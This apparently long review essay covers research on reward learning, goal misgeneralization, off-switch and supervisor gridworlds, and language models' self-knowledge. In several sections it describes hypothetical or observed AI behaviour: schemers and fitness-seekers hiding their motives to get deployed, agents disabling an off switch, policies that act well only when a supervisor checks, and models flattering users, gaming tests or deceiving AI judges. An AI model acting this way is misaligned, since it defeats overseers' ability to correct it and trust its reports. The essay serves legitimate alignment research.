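In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues were the first to show experimentally that a network can keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing something other than what earned it reward. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns a reward of 10 and everything else earns 0. A program generates the levels, so a network can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

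Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train networks to play a game from the screen image. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. They then tested the networks on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The networks still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. When the coin moved, the trained network collected it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because a character crossing the level often runs into the coin by accident. The network's small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

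More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the networks pursued the coin much more reliably if its position was random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that a network trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues found related failures in two kinds of maze:

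- They trained a network to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, so it had learned to follow the colour more than the shape.
- They rewarded another network for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was sensible. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the network still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed its reward.

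Saying that these networks pursued the wrong goal requires a way to tell a goal from a habit. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The left-hand sum averages, over possible reward functions $R$, how likely the behaviour would be from something optimising $R$. The right-hand sum averages over "devices" $d$, which are policies that nothing has optimised. The two $\eta$ terms are the weights given to each reward function and device before anyone sees the behaviour. A policy counts as having misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation but the left-hand sum is, on average, larger than the right-hand one. Its goal is then the reward function that best explains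 the behaviour. Computing these sums is impractical for most problems, so Langosco and colleagues did it only in a small grid world.

This definition concerns behaviour, but parts of the same network can learn different things. Langosco and colleagues found that one training run with one reward function had produced two substitutes for the coin in the CoinRun network: the part that chose actions had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a particular location.

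CoinRun shows that rewarding a network for getting the coin doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue the coin. It gives much less evidence about whether a network would pursue reward itself, because a network that has seen only CoinRun has little opportunity to learn that a program is assigning rewards.

### When pursuing reward would score better

Paul Christiano, who helped develop ways to train AI on human feedback, made the most detailed objection to Turner's prediction. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour pursuing reward.

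Suppose the rubbish robot works in 100 rooms. In 95 of them, the person rewards it for binning the rubbish. The other 5 have a rug, and there the person mistakenly rewards it only for hiding the rubbish under the rug. A robot that always uses the bin earns 95 rewards, and a robot that works out what the person will reward earns 100. If the person never made mistakes, both would earn 100 and the rewards would favour neither. Turner's argument about red objects works only in this second case. Christiano thinks that case is rare, since designers would have to take extraordinary care to make reward match the task perfectly.

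Turner replied that a higher score doesn't explain how training would build such a robot. An update strengthens calculations that help choose the rewarded action. A network that earns reward by leaving a maze has to distinguish exits from walls to choose when to turn right. It doesn't have to calculate anything about the memory location that stores the reward. This argument is convincing for a maze in which reaching the exit always earns the reward, but less convincing for the rooms with rugs, where predicting what the person will reward does help choose the action.

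Christiano also doubted the claim that gradient descent could never introduce thoughts about reward into a network that lacked them. He said the same reasoning would make it equally surprising that GPT-3 came to think about the meanings of words instead of just the statistics of which words occur together. Turner answered that text prediction, unlike reinforcement learning, shows the network the correct output at every step.

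They also disagreed about the evidence from people. Turner had observed that people learn from reward but still care about friends and dogs, and usually don't want to replace them with direct stimulation of their reward circuitry. Christiano thought this was weak evidence, because human brains do much besides reward learning.

A system can also influence which experiences it learns from. Turner imagines one that has often earned a reward of 1 for finding raspberries, and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that getting the blueberry would make it pursue blueberries later, it might stay out of the maze so that it keeps finding raspberries. The reward of 100 would then never update its weights. The researcher Steven Byrnes compared this to avoiding an addictive drug. Another commenter objected that a system able to predict the update could also predict the reward,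 and would go for the blueberry. The commenter expected EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model, to do that, but nobody in the discussion reported testing it.

Avoidance works best when reward diverges from the task only in rare, recognisable situations. If human raters make small errors everywhere, a model can almost always earn slightly more reward by predicting those errors, so it cannot avoid the situations where doing so is rewarded. Byrnes accepted this, other things being equal, but noted that other pressures in training can outweigh a small difference in reward. Regularisation, for example, favours some kinds of weights over others regardless of how much reward they earn.

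### Networks that learn with fixed weights

Turner's argument is about how policy-gradient algorithms use reward. The writer Gwern replied that one can't infer from this what the trained network does, because training can produce a network that itself contains a learning procedure.

Gwern compares two networks trained with REINFORCE to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. One network receives no input and learns always to pull the left lever. If someone freezes its weights and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left forever. The other network, like the RL² network, has a memory and receives its past rewards, so it switches levers after a few failures. Although REINFORCE itself contains no model of the levers, training has given this network the equivalent of one, including how likely a swap is, and the network uses it to get as much reward as possible.

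The lever network disproves any general claim that policy-gradient training can't produce a system that works to increase reward. But Turner calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The lever network never faces that choice, because pulling the right lever is the task, so the example doesn't show that the network would choose reward over a task.

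Other replies pointed to systems that explicitly search for high reward. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The whole system optimises the reward model's score, but the language model inside it may not represent scores. Turner had set such systems aside, suggesting that the most important factor is probably how much of a system's computation goes into search while it runs.

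### Language models already know about reward

Turner has since withdrawn one of his main arguments. In 2022 he argued that a system knows nothing about reward early in training, so the updates have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. By the time it learned the concept, other things would already guide its choices. People develop in roughly this way, coming to value friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

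Language models learn from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, and some of it discusses reward, graders and AI systems that chase high scores. A model may therefore start reinforcement learning already able to represent the idea that an answer would get a high reward. If that idea leads to a rewarded answer, the update can strengthen it. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't analysed pretrained models, and he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then.

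He gives two further reasons for the change. A model may have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs always try to get reward, come to see itself as a clever AI, and act accordingly. He also now thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning by itself won't turn a system into a reward optimiser.

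His revision strengthens Christiano's objection. Grading errors give an advantage to any network that predicts the grader, and a language model already has the concepts to do so.

### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay published in 2026 by an AI safety organisation, extends Christiano's line of thought. It asks which motives would lead an AI to behave in the ways that training and developers select for, and describes three families:

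- **Fitness-seekers** pursue reward, or something else closely tied to being selected.
- **Schemers** try to be selected because it will help them to achieve some other, long-term goal.
- **Kludges** are collections of narrower motives that together happen to produce the selected behaviour.

A fitness-seeker has one simple goal that applies to every task. A schemer also has a goal that applies to every task, but it must also reason that doing well in training serves its long-term plan. That reasoning might fade if training never makes use of it, leaving a fitness-seeker.

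Instead of reward, a fitness-seeker might pursue the return on each action, which counts only the rewards from that action onwards. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode and there is no discounting, every action has the same return, and the two goals lead to the same behaviour. The behaviour can differ if engineers also score individual steps. Suppose they give 2 points for an impressive-looking plan and 10 for a working program, but count the points for the plan only towards the planning step. An AI that cares about the whole episode would write whichever plan leads to the best program. An AI that cares only about the return on its current action might accept a slightly lower chance of a working program in exchange for a more impressive plan.

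A third kind of fitness-seeker wants to be the AI that the developers deploy, even if this means giving up reward now, and it would be harder to detect. Redwood Research describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully give an AI control over its own weights and training inside a sealed environment. An AI that wants reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum if it believes the offer, but one that wants to be deployed should refuse, because accepting would reveal its motive. If developers keep removing the AIs that accept, they may select for AIs that hide what they pursue.

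The essay is theoretical and presents fitness-seekers as far from certain to emerge. Its kludges are close to what Turner expected, since a robot with separate habits for noticing, grabbing and binning rubbish could score very well without a general goal of getting reward. The CoinRun network also fits this family in its training levels, where running right always led to the coin. The disagreement is therefore about which kind of weights training is likely to produce when several kinds would earn almost the same reward.

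### Different graders, different failures

In August 2026 Byrnes proposed that each of the training signals used on language models produces a characteristic kind of bad behaviour:

| Training signal | Typical failure | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating text | Any human vice found in the text | Microsoft's Bing chatbot trying to persuade a journalist to leave his wife |
| Approval from people | Flattery, and telling people what they want to hear | GPT-4o's excessive praise of its users |
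| An automatic checker, such as a set of tests | Ruthlessly satisfying the letter of the check | An OpenAI model hacking the AI company Hugging Face |
| Approval from another language model | Trickery on tasks that are too hard for the judge to follow | Models overselling poor work on difficult projects |

The pattern supports Turner's advice to ask what behaviour a signal will produce, instead of assuming that every signal produces a reward maximiser. Christiano would also predict it, because each failure after the first exploits a weakness of a particular grader. Byrnes describes only behaviour and doesn't address whether deeper motives lie behind it. He also relies on other people's reports and chose his examples to illustrate the pattern, so they can't test it.

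Developers now train language models heavily with both automatic checkers and model judges. Byrnes expects such a model to infer from context which kind of grader it faces, then behave ruthlessly under a checker and deceptively under a judge. A model could do this by reasoning about what the grader will reward, or it could have learned two sets of habits, each triggered by a different kind of task.

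### What would count as pursuing reward

People often cite "reward hacking" by language models as evidence against Turner's view. He replies that the term covers two things. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well. For example, a model asked to write a sorting function might write code that only returns the right answers to the tests it expects. In reward optimisation, a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the scoring program to always return the maximum.

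Turner considers nearly everything observed in language models to be specification gaming, and notes that a model almost never altered its reward function in an Anthropic experiment designed to lead it to do that. But a model can optimise for reward without tampering with its reward function. It could write the fake sorting function to get reward, and the code would look the same as if it had another motive. Turner acknowledges that researchers have no reliable test for this. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training text, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

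He has published conditions under which his prediction would fail. Someone would have to publish a credible result showing a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these:

- Given a clear choice, it picks more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
- This behaviour came from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
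- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward, and doesn't merely find an unintended way to complete the task.

A second prediction is that the behaviour would come from stories about AI. To refute it, researchers would also have to rule out those stories as the cause. They could reproduce the behaviour in a model whose training text never mentioned AI, show that it persists after they remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AIs, or trace it convincingly to reinforcement learning alone.

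Turner's prediction is narrower than Christiano's question because of its condition about influencing the signal. A model that predicts what its grader will reward and writes exactly that, without altering or deceiving the grader, would be reward-seeking by both Christiano's and Redwood Research's definitions. But it would not refute Turner's prediction, no matter how often it chose a higher score over doing the task.

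## When does the training setup limit what a network can learn about itself?

The formalism can affect a network's weights, and so limit what the network learns about itself, in two ways. First, engineers often write an environment's code directly from its mathematical description, so anything the description leaves out is also missing from the training data. Second, many learning algorithms build in assumptions from the formalism, such as that the action a policy selects is the action that takes place. If that assumption is false, the trained policy may still act as though it were true. These effects are the best reason to treat the formalism as more than a description.

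### Hypotheses that training cannot tell apart

Take two hypotheses about a network's place in the world, $H_1$ and $H_2$. For example, $H_1$ might be that it runs on a laptop and $H_2$ that it runs in a data centre. Suppose that for every history $h_t$ and action $a_t$ that can occur in training, both give the same probabilities for the next observation and reward:

$$P(o_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, H_1) = P(o_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, H_2)$$

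The training algorithm computes its updates from these observations and rewards. If the algorithm and the starting weights are also the same, any given sequence of updates has the same probability whichever hypothesis is true. The final weights therefore carry no information about which hypothesis is true.

The network might still come to represent one of the two, but only because of built-in biases, such as its architecture, its starting weights or training's tendency to find simple solutions. Bayesian reasoning has the same limit. Someone who starts by thinking $H_1$ is three times as likely as $H_2$, and then sees only evidence that both predict equally well, will still think $H_1$ is three times as likely.

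The condition applies only to training, and the hypotheses may make different predictions later. In CoinRun, "the coin earns the reward" and "reaching the end of the level earns the reward" fitted the training levels equally well because the coin was always at the end. They made different predictions once the experimenters moved the coin.

### Chess, a visible arm and text about neural networks

Suppose a network starts from random weights and trains only on simulated games of chess. It observes the position, chooses a move, and receives a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The number of chips it runs on and whether someone is about to switch it off don't affect which positions follow which moves, so training can't teach the network about either. It could learn to plan many moves ahead without representing anything beyond the board.

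Suppose a rare sequence of moves triggers a bug that crashes the program. If the engineers discard the games that crash, those games produce no updates. If the program wrongly records a crash as a win, training will make the sequence more likely, so the data now depend on the computer. But the network can predict the results just as well by learning that these moves win as by learning that they crash the computer, so it can fit the data without representing the crash.

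Chess programs often train by playing against copies of themselves, so the network's data depend on its own policy. The network could learn what its opponent tends to play, but not that the opponent is a copy, because a different program with the same tendencies would produce the same games.

If the cleaning robot's camera shows its own arm, training can favour a network that represents the arm as something it controls. The arm usually rises when the policy selects "raise arm", and a clumsy movement may knock over a vase and lower the reward, so "my commands move this arm" and "this arm moves by itself" predict different images and rewards. But the camera doesn't show that a computer inside the robot selects the commands. Training could favour representing the computer only if its condition affected the data, for example if it ran slowly when hot and commands arrived late.

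A language model's training text describes neural networks, computer chips and the way companies train models. Representing these things helps it to predict the text. But a document about a model reads the same whichever network is learning from it, so "this document is about me" and "this document is about another model" can predict the same next word. Later training may separate them, for instance if developers reward the model for giving its own name correctly, or let it run programs on a computer where using too much memory ends the episode. (How much language models actually know about themselves is a question for experiments.)

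The limit depends on all of a network's training combined. If engineers trained a language model further on simulated chess, the games would add no evidence about hardware, but they wouldn't necessarily erase what the model had learned from text.

### An off switch and a flask of whisky

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) designed tests in which an agent moves around a grid of at most ten by ten cells. In two of the tests, events on the grid interfere with the agent's choices.

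In the whisky test, the agent earns 50 for reaching a gold coin and loses 1 for each step. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points, but afterwards an exploration rule picks 90% of its moves at random. It does better by walking around the flask. In the off-switch test, the agent has to cross a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing it until the episode ends. It can prevent this by taking a longer route over a button that disables the switch. Pressing the button earns more reward on average, but the designers want the agent not to press it.

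Leike and colleagues trained several networks for a million steps each. Rainbow, an advanced form of Q-learning, drank the whisky and did not press the button. When they replaced its update rule with Sarsa, it avoided the whisky. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button.

They explained this by the difference between off-policy algorithms, which learn about the best policy while following another, and on-policy algorithms, which learn about the policy they follow. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this isn't the deciding factor. They extended the Markov decision process with a function

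$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that action $a$ actually takes place in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary Markov decision process this is just $\pi(a \mid s)$. In a modified-action process it can be anything, so it can describe a supervisor who overrides the policy, a worn motor or damage to the agent.

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move the estimate towards one of these targets:

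$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Q-learning assumes that the best available action will come next, while Sarsa uses a particular next action $a'$. When something modifies the agent's actions, Sarsa can be extended in two ways. "Virtual Sarsa" takes $a'$ from the policy, ignoring any modification, and "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action actually taken.

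In a simplified whisky test with no discounting and no step penalty, drinking the whisky gives the agent a reward of 5. The agent then has one more choice, worth 50 if it goes right and 0 if it goes left, but the whisky makes that choice a coin flip. Skipping the whisky leads to 50. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both value drinking at 5 + 50 = 55, because both calculate the value as if the agent will go right. Empirical Sarsa values drinking at 5 + 25 = 30, so its agent skips the whisky.

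Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, given enough experience of every state and action, converge on the values that would be correct if nobody modified any actions. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet it ends up agreeing with Q-learning. They also tested an evolution strategy, which scores whole policies by the reward they actually earn:

| Algorithm | How it accounts for the next action | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
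|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Assumes the best one | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Samples one from the unmodified policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Uses the one that took place | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Uses only the total reward | Yes | No |

No algorithm does what the designers want in both tests, because each one either takes the interference into account or doesn't.

In a third test, the agent can do a task in a simulation, for a reward of 0, or in reality, for a reward of 2. In either place it can exploit a flaw to earn 1 more. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3. In 10% of cases, the environment sends the agent to the place it didn't choose.

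Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and were caught, earning an average of about −2.6 per episode. Empirical Sarsa stayed in the simulation and exploited the flaw there, earning about 0.6. The evolution strategy found a policy that behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality, which earns about 2.7. An honest policy would earn about 1.8. Langlois and Everitt argue that the algorithms that got caught may be preferable because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

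All four algorithms were trained on the same decision process with the same rewards, so neither the process nor the rewards determine how a trained policy responds to interference. Q-learning ignores interference because of an assumption in its update rule, and the resulting policy does not maximise the reward the agent actually receives.

The programmer's choice of which action to record also matters. Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after Leike and colleagues changed their code to store the action that took place instead of the one the network proposed. In the whisky test, storing the proposed action would help instead. Proposing "right" after drinking often leads somewhere else, and Q-learning trained on the proposed actions would learn to avoid the flask. Storing the proposed action treats the randomness as part of the environment, which here changes the weights because it changes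 the stored data. This isn't always possible. For example, a supervisor who inspects the whole policy can't be described as part of the environment's response to a single action.

Avoiding the whisky, like avoiding the magnet, doesn't require a self-model. Empirical Sarsa needs only a table with one number for each state and action, and the number for drinking the whisky falls after enough bad episodes.

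### Whether the network can detect an override

*Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the modified-action process as a causal diagram and makes explicit that each decision can depend on the state but not on the result of the modification. A network can therefore get information about an override only from its observations.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies this in simulated drones. A network with a memory steers each drone through traffic towards a destination, and a pilot or safety system sometimes takes over temporarily. The network's observations include the turns the drone made, but not who chose them. If the pilot or safety system makes a turn the network might also have chosen, the observations can be equally consistent with either having chosen it.

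Overrides made the traffic situation harder to decode from the network's memory, and the drones collided more often after the network regained control. Conrad and colleagues then added two inputs, the network's previous proposed action and a flag showing whether it had been overridden. The best of three designs using these inputs had 74% fewer collisions after an override than the standard network, which was also trained with overrides, and it flew equally well when nobody intervened. The two networks also differed in structure, so the extra information may not explain the whole improvement.

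The training code also had to account for overrides. During an override, the reward results from the supervisor's action, but the standard update would credit it to the network's proposed action. Conrad and colleagues therefore set the advantage to zero for those steps when updating the policy.

### The same tests with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models the gridworlds as text, without explaining the rules or the aims. All four models they tested, including GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, came close to the maximum score in the whisky test. A high score alone doesn't show that a model worked out how the flask would affect its choices.

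One version of Qwen left the off switch enabled in the off-switch test without understanding that there was one. Its score of 41 on a measure of safety with a maximum of about 40 made it appear to behave safely, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect. It walked into the cell, and when the program stopped it, it concluded that it must have picked the item up.

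Language models may also know about alcohol, and about these tests, from their training text. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reduces the effect of knowing about alcohol by describing the whisky only as an "item" worth 5 points. The description doesn't mention that the item randomises the agent's actions, so an agent has to discover this from experience.

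In another gridworld, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present and nothing if the supervisor is absent. The grid shows whether the supervisor is there. In 2017, A2C and Rainbow both learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. If the grid hadn't shown the supervisor, no policy could have based its choice on whether one was there, so training couldn't have favoured that distinction.

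### Learners that influence their own future data

Training can also select for effects that the stated objective leaves out. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied learners whose behaviour changes the data they receive later in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). For example, a news recommender can improve its accuracy by predicting what its users will click, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. They call such a change in users auto-induced distributional shift. The incentive to cause it is "revealed" to a learner that would learn to act on it given unlimited training, and "hidden" otherwise.

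Their simplest reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the present reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates receives 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the objective counted only the present reward. Always defecting is optimal under that objective, and the agent almost always learned to defect when trained with REINFORCE alone.

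Adding population-based training changed the result. This method trains many agents at once with gradient updates and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards and the discount factor stayed the same. An agent that has been cooperating benefits from its own earlier choices, so it scores well when the program chooses which agents to copy. Agents learned to cooperate even when the program made copies after every step, probably because an agent that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated a moment ago.

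Q-learning can produce cooperation without a population. In three of five runs with a discount factor of 0, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It had mostly defected during periods when it was already defecting and earned −0.5, and mostly cooperated during periods when it earned 0. The agent can't observe its previous action, so it can't separate the effect of its present choice from that of the last one.

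Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each learner's cooperation went to another learner. This worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner but also changed the users' interests faster and further.

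Like the predictor in Kosoy's example, these policies adapt to their own influence without representing it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each policy that population-based training selected is a single number that sets the probability of defecting, and it receives no observations. What training can favour depends on everything that determines which weights are kept, including code outside the stated objective.

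### Whether a general agent must have a model of itself

A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, seems to imply that capable agents must learn a great deal about their situation. It states that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals has learned a model of its environment. The assumptions are:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities don't change over time.
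- Every state can be reached from every other state.
- The agent observes the whole state and chooses its actions without randomness.
- The agent accepts different goals, including sequences of up to $n$ subgoals. For each goal, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

An outside observer can then use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

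$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1 - P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent choices between two goals. Suppose we want to know how often the cleaning robot succeeds when it vacuums a dirty kitchen that keeps getting dirty again. We ask the robot to vacuum it ten times and aim for either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. Its first move shows which goal it chose. If the true probability of success is 0.8, the chance of at most seven successes is 32% and the chance of at most eight is 62%. An optimal robot therefore switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches 8, which gives an estimate of 8/10.

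The estimate improves with longer sequences. For $P$ = 0.8, $n$ = 101 and $\delta$ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states. This version recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

The result provably doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can choose perfectly while its choices reveal nothing definite about the probabilities.

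The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't show how the agent uses this information or whether the agent plans with it. Researchers therefore still need experiments on the network to show that it represents its environment.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't observe the whole state. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This doesn't contradict the limit on what training can teach, because the theorem assumes an agent that is good at achieving goals about the real states and doesn't explain how training could produce one. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without modeling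 the underlying world. A chess network whose goals are all positions on the board fits this description, so the theorem doesn't imply that it models the computer it runs on.

The theorem doesn't imply a self-model either. The environment it recovers is everything the formalism places outside the agent, and the agent's actions are inputs to it, as they are for AIXI. If the robot's arm and battery are part of the environment's state, an agent that satisfies the theorem's assumptions must have information about how they respond to commands. This is knowledge of its body, but it needn't include the fact that the body is its own or that a computer inside the body selects the commands.

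One could try to include the computer in the environment's state as well, so that the agent would need to know how likely a magnet is to corrupt it. But the theorem assumes that the policy is a fixed function that keeps its guaranteed success rate, and a corrupted computer would carry out a different function. The theorem also requires every state to be reachable from every other, so it excludes permanent damage such as an anvil destroying the computer, which is one of the cases where a self-model would matter most.

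Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a broader result with a weaker conclusion. Whenever an agent successfully regulates something, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from its senses. This holds even when the agent regulates its own internal state, though the beliefs are still about the environment. The beliefs may be trivial, and they are part of the observer's interpretation, so a robot that keeps its own temperature steady need not contain a model of itself.

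## What do trained networks represent about themselves?

The theorems don't settle whether a particular network has a model of itself, so researchers have to examine trained networks. Networks trained only on a game are the simplest to study, because all their information comes from the game and researchers can change their activations and see what they do next.

### A maze and a box-pushing puzzle

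Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun networks, also trained networks to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. After training, when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the networks sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of these networks, which has 3.5 million weights.

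About halfway through this network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of the grids, positive values marked the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze while replacing those 11 grids with the ones from another maze, and checked its most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The swap changed that move in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore mostly, but not only, represent the location of the cheese.

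Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the mouse to a spot with no cheese. This is strong evidence that the network represents the cheese's location, since the altered network acts as if the cheese were there. Moving the actual cheese redirected the mouse more reliably, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it that nobody has found.

None of these activations represents the network itself. The network also has to find the mouse in the image to choose a move, but the mouse is a drawing on a screen, and the network could find it without representing that a network controls it.

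In Sokoban, a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game without any built-in search or model of the rules. The network has a memory and processes each board three times before it chooses a move.

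Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would keep a plan containing two facts about each square: the direction from which the character will next enter it, and the direction in which the character will next push a box off it. Probes given the network's activations predicted both facts far more accurately than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the decoded plans usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The plans improved when Bush and colleagues made the character stand still for five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

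They then altered the plans. In levels built with a short route and a long one, they added activation patterns that marked the short route as unused and pointed towards the long one. The character then solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of attempts, depending on which layer they altered. When the routes were for a box instead of the character, the rate was 56–81%. Random patterns of similar size worked at most 34% of the time.

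These plans are closer to self-knowledge than the cheese grids are, because they predict what the network will do. But they describe those actions only as movements of the character and the boxes. Bush and colleagues also gave the network boards with no character to push the boxes, so none of its moves could have any effect. It still planned routes from boxes to targets, although the plan sometimes disappeared later, which the researchers couldn't explain.

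Neither group looked for a representation of the network or of the computer it runs on. There is little reason to expect one, as with a network trained only on simulated chess.

### What language models can learn from text

Language models can also learn about themselves from training text that describes language models. In 2024 Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), the tests include reporting facts such as a model's training data, recognising text the model wrote, identifying where it is running, and following instructions that depend on self-knowledge.

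A model can pass many of these tests without examining itself. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is true when GPT-4o writes it, but the model probably got the name from its prompt or its later training, as Binder, Chua and colleagues point out in *Looking Inward* (2024). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, questions whether SAD measures situational awareness specifically, because models that do well on it also tend to do well on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The review calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicting, but the studies it covers date from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a lot since.

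The models that Laine and colleagues tested are now several generations old, but researchers still use parts of the dataset. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) and *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) both use its questions about whether a model's developers are currently overseeing it. These questions have been public for two years, so a model may have seen them in training. The second paper checks for this by measuring how predictable the wording is to a model, since memorised text is unusually predictable.

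### Predicting their own answers

Binder and colleagues looked for self-knowledge that a model couldn't have learned from text. They asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second letter. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", it should reply "u". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

They did badly at first, so Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Binder and colleagues also trained other models on the same facts about the first one. If a model's knowledge of its answers came only from these examples, a different model should have learned just as much from them. It didn't:

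| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, since its accuracy levelled off at about 35%. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point when predicting itself.

Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it answered other prompts too. They did not train it again to predict its own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

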